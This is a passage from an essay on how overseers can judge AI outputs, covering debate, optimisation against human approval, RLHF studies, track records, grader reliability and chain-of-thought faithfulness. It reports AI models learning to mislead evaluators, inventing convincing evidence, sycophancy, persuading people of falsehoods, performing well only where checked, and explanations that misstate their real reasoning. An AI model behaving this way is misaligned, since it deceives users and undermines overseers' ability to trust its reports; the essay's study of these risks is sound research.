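In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the speaker hopes that debates will end with a person who fully understands why the answer is correct and hardly has to defer to the AI. A judge who catches Alice falsely claiming that there are 26 primes up to 100 comes close to this. If Alice correctly says 25 and wins, the judge understands only one of the hundred numbers. For the rest, she has to trust that Bob could and would have exposed a lie, and that she would have recognised it.

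Debate reduces an argument that nobody can check to one step that the judge can check. That step is useful evidence for the original conclusion only if the truth has an advantage in debate. The judge can't settle whether it does by examining the step more carefully, and a second debate about the question would depend on the same advantage. She needs results from debates on questions with known answers, and in those results the advantage has varied with the judge and even with a word limit. An engineer judging a debate about a reactor would want to see such results for reactor questions, with judges who know about as much as she does.

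## What happens when arguments are selected for human approval

Most people who read an AI's argument have no second AI to argue against it. They rely on signs that usually go with good reasoning, such as specific evidence, consistent steps and plain wording. The engineer knows that a safety report with worked figures and sources is usually better than one without them, but she learned this from reports by people who mostly wanted to get the reactor right. If a developer has trained an AI on the approval of readers like her, the AI has had many thousands of chances to learn what such readers accept. *Optimisation pressure* is the degree to which selection or training has favoured outputs that score well with a judge. Under enough optimisation pressure, signs that used to indicate truth can become unreliable.

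### The best-looking argument of a thousand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, explained why in a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), using the example of a search engine that finds omelet recipes by counting how often a page contains the word "omelet". This works while people write pages without trying to raise the count, because pages that mention omelets a lot tend to be about omelets. Once spammers notice and fill pages that sell Viagra with the word "omelet", the count becomes a poor guide to which pages are about omelets.

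Yudkowsky put the same point into a simple model. An argument has a true quality $V$, and the judge misjudges it by an error $D$, so its apparent quality is $U = V + D$. Picking the argument with the highest $U$ favours high quality, but it also favours large errors in the argument's favour. If $V$ and $D$ are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero, the expected true quality of an argument that scores $u$ is

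$$E[V \mid U=u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(D)}.$$

With variances of 1 and 10, an argument that scores 11 has an expected true quality of 1, and the other 10 points are error. A longer search makes the winner look much better and be slightly better:

| Arguments to choose from | Expected score of the winner | Its true quality | The judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
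| 10 | 5.10 | 0.46 | 4.64 |
| 1,000 | 10.75 | 0.98 | 9.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.13 | 1.47 | 14.66 |

A perfect judge choosing from the same thousand arguments would get a true quality of about 3.24. Still, the best-looking argument is better than average, because a high score is easier to reach with some real quality behind it. An error of 10 is nearly three times as likely as an error of 11, so an argument that scores 11 probably had some help from its merits. (It still has about a 15% chance of being worse than average.)

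When experts rated AI responses about mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), differences between the responses accounted for only 8.7% of the variation in the ratings on one factor, which concerned boundaries. This is close to the one eleventh, or 9.1%, implied by the ten-to-one ratio in Yudkowsky's example. Averaging over many raters would cancel out their individual quirks but not the errors they share, and an AI can exploit a shared error with every reader.

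Even the small advantage of the best-looking argument can disappear if the judge's errors are much larger for some arguments than for others. Suppose that her error has a variance of 1 for most arguments, but that one argument in a hundred is about a subject she doesn't understand, where the variance is 100. An argument that scores 3 is then almost certainly an ordinary one, with an expected true quality of about 1.5. An argument that scores 11 almost certainly comes from the unfamiliar subject, and its expected quality is only about 0.1, so the judge would do better to choose the one that scores 3. If arguments on the unfamiliar subject are also worse by one unit on average, perhaps because nobody catches their mistakes, the expected quality at a score of 11 falls to about −0.9, well below what she would get by choosing at random.

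Heavy-tailed errors can have a similar effect. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the judge's errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution. An error of 100 is then only 2% less likely than an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of real quality. An argument that scores 11 has an expected true quality of about 0.18, and one that scores 100 has about 0.02. As the search covers more arguments, the winner's expected quality approaches the average.

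Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion. He thinks that people's ability to recognise good arguments evolved to cope with human persuaders, and that a sufficiently powerful search for high ratings would break it in ways nobody could foresee. He compares this to Rowhammer, a computer attack in which repeatedly writing to one part of memory changes a protected bit nearby. A programmer who didn't know about the attack could read the code and not see why it would work. The model alone doesn't support a conclusion this strong. It takes the size of the judge's errors as given and doesn't cover how easily an AI could find them, and both have to be determined by experiment.

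### Training a model on approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the first model to score well with the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects people's judgments of the outputs. One small model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, while another wrote short programs. Thirty-five paid readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

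| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The students put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and writing slightly more tests. The outputs had lost the faults that people usually notice. Before RLHF, the model sometimes set out to defend answer A but ended up arguing for B, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented statistics were more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that a student wrote for them.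 In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported serious problems in the original study's code. The training software had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length, and in roughly 87% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never received the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, because the reward model could only reward arguments for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

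They then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the study with human readers. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, the original researchers reply that cutting text is common in training. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real supervisors don't have time to check long documents.

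The critique seems right that little can be learned from the experiment about ordinary RLHF. But the readers did accept more wrong answers, and the situation the researchers describe in their reply is fairly close to the engineer's. If she rates reports without being able to check the 180 pages, she too can only reward them for sounding right. The two sets of results are consistent with the idea that training on approval teaches a model to be right when the judge can see what makes an answer right, and otherwise to sound plausible. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled people far less often.

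*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines why models tell people what they want to hear. It gives conditions under which a slant in people's preferences carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that models learn a more general indifference to truth, which leads to flattery, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The engineer's twelve accurate citations are an example of paltering.

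One possible remedy is to tell the model during training how strict its evaluator is, and then ask it to act as though the evaluator were strict. In an experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), this cut the false-positive rate, the study's measure of sycophancy, from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. But three of the nine training runs stayed sycophantic. The method also needs correct labels for strictness, so somebody has to know which evaluators are easy to fool.

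### What explanations do to readers

An AI's explanations can mislead readers even if nobody has trained it to persuade them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Participants who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. This rose to 73% with relevant passages from Wikipedia and to 74% with a short explanation from ChatGPT. Participants took about a minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

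The average combines two very different results. People who read ChatGPT's explanation judged the claim correctly 87% of the time when its verdict was right, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 49% for people who saw those same claims without help. Readers therefore accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts.

These figures suggest that ChatGPT was right in roughly 83% of the verdicts that readers accepted and more than half of those they rejected, compared with 78% of all its verdicts. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading the explanations would have scored 78%, slightly better than the people who read them.

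Showing readers the case for and against each claim, much like a one-round debate, raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. Readers who recognised that an explanation was wrong most often did so because it contradicted itself. Looking for contradictions is a fragile defence, because Wen and colleagues found that arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after RLHF.

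Length can also make an answer more convincing without making it easier to judge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people estimated how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers. With long explanations, people rated a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 57% when the AI gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was, and about 60% with the models' default explanations. The models' internal probabilities ranked the correct answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

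Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched these internal probabilities, with "I am not sure" on the doubtful answers and "I am sure" on the others. People's confidence became more accurate, although their own answers did not improve. This change is easy to make, but it works only while the model has no incentive to sound sure. If an AI were rewarded for readers' confidence, it would have a reason to write at length and never express doubt.

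More recent results are mixed. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), raters were more confident in their wrong answers when given the most explanation (3.90 on average) than when given the least (3.46), though their confidence also tracked their accuracy somewhat better. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation much affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, and the choice of dataset mattered more.

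### Persuasion against accuracy

The largest study of deliberate persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 people, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. These methods worked by getting the models to find and use information quickly, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

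This looks very much like selection on $U$. Specific facts are usually a good sign in an argument, and people are right to respond to them. Models under pressure to persuade made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. But the study measured the accuracy of the claims, not of the opinions people ended up with, and many political questions have no agreed answer. Stafford (2025) notes in *Language models are persuasive* that the participants were UK adults and that a related study tested voters in the US, Canada and Poland.

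People can also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 discussions on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes it. Replies were more likely to succeed if they conceded a point (coefficient +0.86) or showed empathy (+0.39). The coefficient for logic and evidence was slightly negative (−0.16). Users may turn to evidence in the harder disagreements, so this doesn't show that evidence puts people off. But an AI trained on these outcomes would learn to concede and sympathise, which it could do equally well for a true or a false claim.

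*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) examines whether AI misleads people as effectively as it corrects them. It might be less effective at misleading them, because people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. But an AI told to mislead can invent evidence, so it might do equally well. As the title says, AI can persuade people of conspiracy theories, so any advantage the truth has is not enough to protect them.

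### How much selection human judgement can take

Some commenters on Ngo's post doubted that human judgement is so easy to break. Ngo had cited Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people evolved explicit reasoning largely to persuade others and evaluate their arguments. Yudkowsky objected that if arguments served only to win people over, human standards for a good argument would be arbitrary, and nobody could use them to build a spaceship. Ngo agreed that the standards are not arbitrary. He argued that while speakers tried to convince listeners, listeners tried to tell better arguments from worse ones, so human judgement developed among people trying to exploit it.

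This is a good reason to expect people to resist ordinary persuasion, and it fits the finding that readers accepted more correct explanations than wrong ones. It is a weaker reason to expect them to resist an AI that searches much harder for persuasive arguments than any human speaker. Ngo accepts that human judgement fails at some point. He hopes debate will push that point back far enough for people to solve the alignment problem with AI's help.

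Developers could also select less strongly for human approval. One suggestion is that an AI only has to perform at about human level, since people could then run many copies of it. Ofer, another commenter, worried that this may be harder than it sounds, because getting an AI to stop at human level and behave well may be a much narrower target than getting it the highest possible rating. Similarly, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a master than one whose games experts can't distinguish from a master's.

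The selection model partly supports mild selection. In the example with the unfamiliar subject, a score of 3 was a much better sign than a score of 11. But a judge can't tell from a single argument how much selection produced it. The developer may have trained the AI on a huge number of ratings and then picked the best of several hundred drafts. Any limit on selection would therefore have to apply to the developer. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use human ratings to advertise their models as well as to train them.

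A third commenter, William_S, suggested judging each step separately. If an AI could output only single steps of a mathematical proof, and the judge couldn't see the earlier steps, the AI would have little room to manipulate her. A harder theorem needs more steps, but not necessarily harder ones. William_S thought it was hard to know whether other kinds of argument could be judged this way. The mistakes in Ought's experiment with film reviews suggest that many can't.

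### Measuring whether the truth is easier to argue for

All three replies assume that true claims keep some advantage over false ones. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden proposes measuring that advantage by comparing how good an AI is at persuading people of true things with how good it is at persuading them of anything. He calls this *asymmetric persuasion*. He cites an early test called "web of lies", in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things. He also points out that measuring whether someone was persuaded is easier than measuring whether they were persuaded of something true, which may be why developers are more likely to optimise for persuasion alone.

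Even a clear advantage for the truth may not make people more accurate. Suppose that true and false arguments are equally common, and that a share $a$ of people start out with the right answer. Let $T$ be the share of people who start out wrong and change their minds after a true argument, and $F$ the share who start out right and change their minds after a false one. Accuracy rises only if

$$\frac{T}{F} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

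The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues shows how this works. For its single AI advisers, $T$ was 75% and $F$ was 51%, a ratio of about 1.47, so the truth had a real advantage. But 61.4% of the judgements were right at the start, so accuracy would have risen only with a ratio above 1.59. The better informed people are, the larger the advantage has to be. (If the AI argues for the truth more often than not, a smaller advantage is enough.)

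The ratio also applies only to the amount of optimisation pressure in the test. Training an AI to be more persuasive could raise $F$ faster than $T$, and the fall in accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues found makes this a concern. A useful test would measure the ratio at several levels of optimisation pressure, using an AI that misleads as effectively as it can.

Finnveden suggests running such tests on forecasts of events one to twelve months away, because the outcomes will be known soon enough to score the forecasts. One team would try to help participants forecast as accurately as possible, and another would use an AI to mislead them as subtly as it could. If participants who took the second team's advice made terrible forecasts without noticing, overseers should assume that a deceptive AI could mislead them too, including on longer-range questions that can't be scored in time. He expects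 the results to differ between technical questions and politically charged ones. The closest equivalent for the engineer would be to have an AI argue equally hard for old reactor designs that passed their physical tests and for ones that failed, and see which arguments convinced engineers who didn't know the results.

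## Trusting an AI because of its record

An overseer can also ignore the AI's arguments and check how often it has been right. People rely on thermometers this way, and BonJour thought an outside observer could rely on Norman the clairvoyant in the same way. The overseer scores the AI on questions with known answers, uses the score to estimate how often it is wrong, and assumes that the estimate holds for her new question. An AI can't raise this score by being persuasive. The main difficulty is the final assumption, because the new question may differ from the old ones.

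### How much 300 correct answers show

Suppose the engineer asks the AI 300 questions whose answers she knows, and it gets them all right. If its true error rate is $p$ and its errors are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 4.9%. Setting the chance to exactly 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

so she can put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A good shortcut is that $n$ answers without an error put the rate below about $3/n$. She would need 3,000 correct answers to get below one in a thousand, and three million to get below one in a million. Records are therefore much better at showing that an AI is usually right than at showing that it is almost never wrong.

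As with the random test for primes, the 5% is a limit on how often a bad system would pass, not the chance that a system is bad given that it passed. The difference matters when a system was chosen because it passed. If a developer tests 20 systems that are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63%, and customers may hear only about that one.

The errors also have to be independent. If the 300 questions are really 30 problems in ten slightly different versions, a perfect score may be little better evidence than 30 correct answers, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to almost 10%.

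### A test that exposed errors in the answer key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. Experts contributed the problems, and a typical one would take a leading specialist about a day or less. They are "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to a new case. One, for example, is to repeat in four dimensions a calculation that a 2020 paper did for five-dimensional spacetime. The agents could search the web and run code, and they were graded only on their final answers.

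GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and GLM 5.3, the weakest of the five agents, solved 21. No agent solved the problem that Astra missed, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. Each agent took the test once. Astra made only one error in 50, but its true error rate on such problems could still be as high as 9% at 95% confidence.

Astra's score looked lower at first because several of its other answers didn't match the experts' solutions. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

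This shows that people can score an AI that calculates better than they do, as long as somebody investigates the questions on which the AI and the answer key disagree. Suppose the key is wrong 5% of the time and the AI 1% of the time, independently. They will disagree on about 6% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in about five out of six of those cases. An examiner who trusted the key would estimate the AI's error rate at about six times its true value.

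Investigating disagreements corrects the score in only one direction, though. If an expert and the AI make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to recheck the answer. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely.

The test also shows why it matters whether problems are independent. GLM solved fewer problems with web access (21) than without it (26), largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

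### Which questions a record is about

Process reliabilism makes a belief's justification depend on the reliability of the process that produced it, but that process can be described more or less broadly. The engineer's AI is answering a question, answering an engineering question, and using a simulation method that it devised. Each description picks out a different class of cases with its own error rate. The narrowest class contains only the present question, so its error rate is either 0% or 100%. Philosophers call the problem of choosing a class the *generality problem*. Feldman and Conee argued in the 1990s that reliabilists have no principled way to solve it.

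An overseer faces the same problem, and for her, the more relevant classes also contain less evidence. Here are some invented figures for the engineer's AI:

| Class of questions | Answers checked | Errors | Error rate at most (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1,000 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Reactor cooling | 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| Reactor cooling, by a method the AI devised | 5 | 0 | 45% |
| This reactor with two pumps off | 0 | 0 | 100% |

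The top row has a very good number, but it may not apply to the engineer's question. Suppose one engineering question in 500 needs a new simulation method, and the AI gets all of these wrong. Its overall error rate could still be as low as 0.2%, and a random sample of 300 questions would include none that need a new method about 55% of the time. The engineer's limit of 1% would then be correct for engineering questions in general, but useless if hers is one that needs a new method.

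The choice of class matters because some classes group questions that AIs tend to get wrong for the same reason. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that strong models usually apply the right physics but sometimes give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asks for. In TheoPhysEval, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM similarly used the published five-dimensional formulas for the four-dimensional problem. An overseer whose question looks like a famous one with a condition changed should therefore want the AI's record on questions of that kind. Its average over ordinary questions would probably overstate its reliability on them.

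Place matters too. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' own. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, uses it as an example of an algorithm that may be only locally reliable. (Agreeing with doctors is not the same as being right, and according to press reports, IBM had exaggerated many of its claims for the system.)

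A record also comes from a particular version of an AI. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss records of whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. They point out that nobody understands well how far such results still hold after the AI is updated or the people using it change. The results also depend on ground truth, so they arrive after the decisions they might have guided.

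The engineer can remove some of these differences by checking a random sample of the AI's past answers to users' questions, since the AI can't prepare for a test that is chosen after it has answered. But she can only score answers that somebody is able to check, so she can't score one that needs 180 uncheckable pages.

### Good solvers that are poor graders

Even a record on exactly the right problems may not carry over to a different task. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built the VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning") dataset by taking maths problems with correct solutions and spoiling the reasoning while leaving the answer right. They removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, replaced the reasoning with a circular argument, or deleted from the question a fact that the solution needed.

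In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The spoiled solution's answer is 20 trucks, and its justification is the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and similar made-up ideas. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain.

The nine models in the study solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. But they recognised only 25.2% (OpenAI's o1) to 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) of the spoiled solutions as flawed. They graded well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. The study also tested 195 people on some of the easier problems. They solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the spoiled solutions, a much smaller gap.

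Sun and colleagues think the models often accept a solution once they see the answer they expect. Many solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and some noticed an odd step but invented a justification for it. To test this explanation, the researchers examined cases where spoiled solutions had fooled four openly available models. They replaced the models' internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed, so the right answer was helping to cause the mistakes.

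Some of the spoiled solutions are open to dispute, since a reader might reasonably think that a solution with a missing step is just brief, and people did little better than chance on these. The study also covers only maths. Still, Sun and colleagues give a strong reason not to appoint an AI as a judge or critic just because it is good at solving problems. It needs a separate record as a grader, and that record should include bad arguments for true conclusions, because otherwise an AI that only checks answers would look like a careful reader.

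### Computational reliabilism

A method can also have an impressive record without a sensible basis. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a classifier on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where guessing scores 0.5. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests the original result depended on some real difference between the two sets of photos.

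Durán argues that this doesn't justify anyone in believing that a particular person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the classifier had no connection to what anyone knows about these. He proposes *computational reliabilism*, which applies Goldman's theory to algorithms, so that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. By "reliable" Durán means that the algorithm tends to give true outputs, which a record alone can't establish.

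He therefore looks for three types of *reliability indicators*. Technical indicators include accuracy, tests against independent data, and whether similar methods have worked before. Scientific indicators concern whether the algorithm draws on established theory and expert knowledge. Social indicators come from other researchers, who test the outputs, try to replicate them and argue about them.

A model for predicting the risk from pneumonia shows why accuracy alone isn't enough reason to trust a model. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct. But the patients it learned from had received different care depending on their medical history, while doctors assumed that it compared patients under the same care. If asthma patients did well because hospitals treated them more intensively, a hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would remove the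 treatment that made the prediction accurate. Checking the model against more past patients wouldn't reveal the problem, but a doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthma might see it at once.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, agree that people can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings. They consider using machine learning to speed up radio-telescope data analysis, which has become so slow that an image from 2018 observations appeared only in 2024. They would trust machine learning only where other methods provide independent checks, and in those cases they see little need for it to be explainable. The engineer would find this condition hard to meet, because she had no other method when she turned to the AI's new simulation method.

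Durán doesn't settle how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. The face classifier is an easy case because its accuracy was the only thing in its favour. An AI with an excellent record in a field where nobody understands its methods is a much harder case, and the theory gives an overseer little help with it.

Internalists object that reliability is not enough. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that people have knowledge only if they grasp the reasons for what they believe. He worries that people who settle for reliable answers will gradually lose the habit of understanding. Durán's definition is open to the internalist objection, because a user could meet the definition while knowing as little about the algorithm as Norman knew about his clairvoyance.

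His indicators partly answer the objection, since an overseer can look up many of them. If the engineer knows the AI's record, she has a reason to trust it that Truetemp never had, provided the record doesn't rest on the AI's own verdicts (a circularity called bootstrapping). That reason may entitle her to sign, but because it concerns the AI rather than the reactor, it won't help her if the coolant does something unexpected.

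### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the more practical question of how a novice can decide between two experts who disagree. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. All five are available for AI systems, but some are much weaker evidence than they are for people.

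A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but she can watch how two experts argue. If one always has an answer to the other's points and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is more doubtful about speed and polish, which a well-coached witness can have without knowing much. They are even weaker evidence of expertise in an AI, because models answer quickly and fluently whether or not they are right.

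*Agreement.* A second expert's support may add nothing, however reliable that expert is. Suppose that two experts, $X$ and $Y$, both endorse a claim $H$. Their combined support for it depends on the product

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ stand for the two endorsements. If the second expert is just as likely to go along with the first when $H$ is false as when it is true, the second fraction is 1 and the agreement is worthless. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers. A thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru does alone.

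AI models aren't followers of each other, but many have learned from much the same text. Suppose that each model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that "yes" and "no" are equally often right. The chance that a unanimous answer is right depends on how the models' errors are related:

| How the errors are related | Two models agree | Ten models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98.8% | Almost 100% |
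| All models copy one | 90% | 90% |
| 6% of questions fool every model; other errors are independent | 93% | 91% |

In the last row, agreement among ten models is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two. All ten models answer an ordinary question correctly only about 65% of the time, but they always agree on a question they all get wrong in the same way, perhaps because of a mistake in a widely copied textbook.

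TheoPhysEval provides a little evidence that models share errors. On the four-dimensional problem, three models from different companies all calculated lengths instead of areas when they had no web access. An overseer who wants to treat agreement as evidence should look for a second source that could have detected the error. Goldman says a second expert can do this by reaching the conclusion by a separate route, such as another experiment, or by critically examining the first expert's reasons.

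People's abilities tend to go together, so a person who passes a demanding exam can usually do related work. The VAIR results suggest that this is much less true of AI. In that study, people were about as good at grading as at solving, while the models were nearly perfect at one and often poor at the other. The same mark on an engineering exam would therefore be weaker evidence of related abilities in an AI than in a graduate.

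As an example of bias, Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI developers often publish their own test results and have a similar interest in good ones. A bias that affects a whole field is harder for a novice to spot, because everyone she might ask shares it. If most developers train their models on human approval, asking another company's model may not avoid the bias.

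Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence for whether to trust them. She can check answers she couldn't have worked out herself, because a question can become easier with time. Only an expert can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. A person who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it works after someone else has repaired it. People can check an AI's record in almost the same way, without an answer key written by experts who might be wrong.

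### From easy questions to hard ones

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, from evaluating the process that produced it, which includes the AI and how its developers made it. He points out that most real evaluation mixes the two. The engineer evaluates the output when she reads her twenty pages, and the process when she looks at the AI's record.

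Evaluating a process can also involve more than counting its past successes. *Evaluating expertise*, a post on judging human experts, contrasts a "black box" view, based only on an expert's past accuracy, with a "clear box" view, based on how the expert reaches conclusions. The clear-box view can help when an expert has no track record, or when it is unclear how far their skill extends.

Carlsmith suggests a way to extend an AI's record to questions that nobody can check. Suppose that people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. He describes a leading example as work on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which is research on whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor and outperform it. In a 2023 experiment,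 OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

Carlsmith accepts that the method fails if an AI deliberately manipulates the evidence, such as by doing well only on questions it expects people to check. A commenter on the essay thinks it can also fail without deceit, if the AI has learned to produce what looks good to people. On levels 1 and 2, where people are competent judges, what looks good to them is also what is good, but on level 3 the two differ. Level 2 could include questions with known answers that people usually get wrong, to show earlier which of the two the AI has learned to produce.

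Trusting an AI because of its record requires known answers to check its past work against, and AI safety research often lacks them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect AI research on questions without known answers to contain systematic errors that nobody detects.

Recent results give no general reason to expect success on easy questions to carry over to harder ones. In Sedoc and colleagues' simulations, a small model's approval was good evidence on graduate-level science questions but no evidence on a harder test. Models in the VAIR study also graded worse when the problems were harder. But the levels may be misleading, because they reflect how hard questions are for people. The models that can solve research problems in physics also missed flaws in solutions to primary-school arithmetic. Level 3 might be easier for an AI than some tasks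 at level 1.

Consistency checks work at any level, because they don't require the right answer. If an AI gives two different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. An AI whose answers conflict on 10% of questions when asked twice must therefore have an average error rate of at least 5%. Even complete agreement doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate, because an AI can repeat the same mistake. In TheoPhysEval, Opus 5.5 attempted every problem once with web access and once without. On one problem, it used starting values from a related paper instead of those in the question, but only when it had web access, so comparing the two attempts would have revealed a conflict. On another, it reached the same wrong conclusion about an infinite series both times.

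Forecasts can be checked like the eclipse prediction in Goldman's example, by waiting to see what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes, so it can't expect to gain by sounding surer than it is. For the record to be good evidence, the events also have to be reasonably independent, because fifty correct forecasts about one election may all depend on the same lucky guess.

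Another commenter argued that people eventually notice most bad work, because the code doesn't run or the customers don't come. He made an exception for work like bridge design, where failure comes much later and is catastrophic. Reactors are a similar case, so the engineer can't wait for two pumps to fail. But she could ask the AI to predict temperatures in milder tests the plant has already scheduled, such as switching off one pump at low power, and write down its predictions beforehand. If the AI uses the same simulation method for these tests, the results would start to fill the third row of her table, where she had only five answers.

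## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A record can show the engineer how often the AI is right, but not why it gave a particular answer. To find out why, she might read the AI's own explanation. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer.

She can treat these steps as an argument, and check whether they support the conclusion, or as a report of how the model reached its answer. The same text can be a good argument but a false report. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it got its answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.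 That method proves that the answer is 95, but the description left out the lookup.

### When it matters how the AI got there

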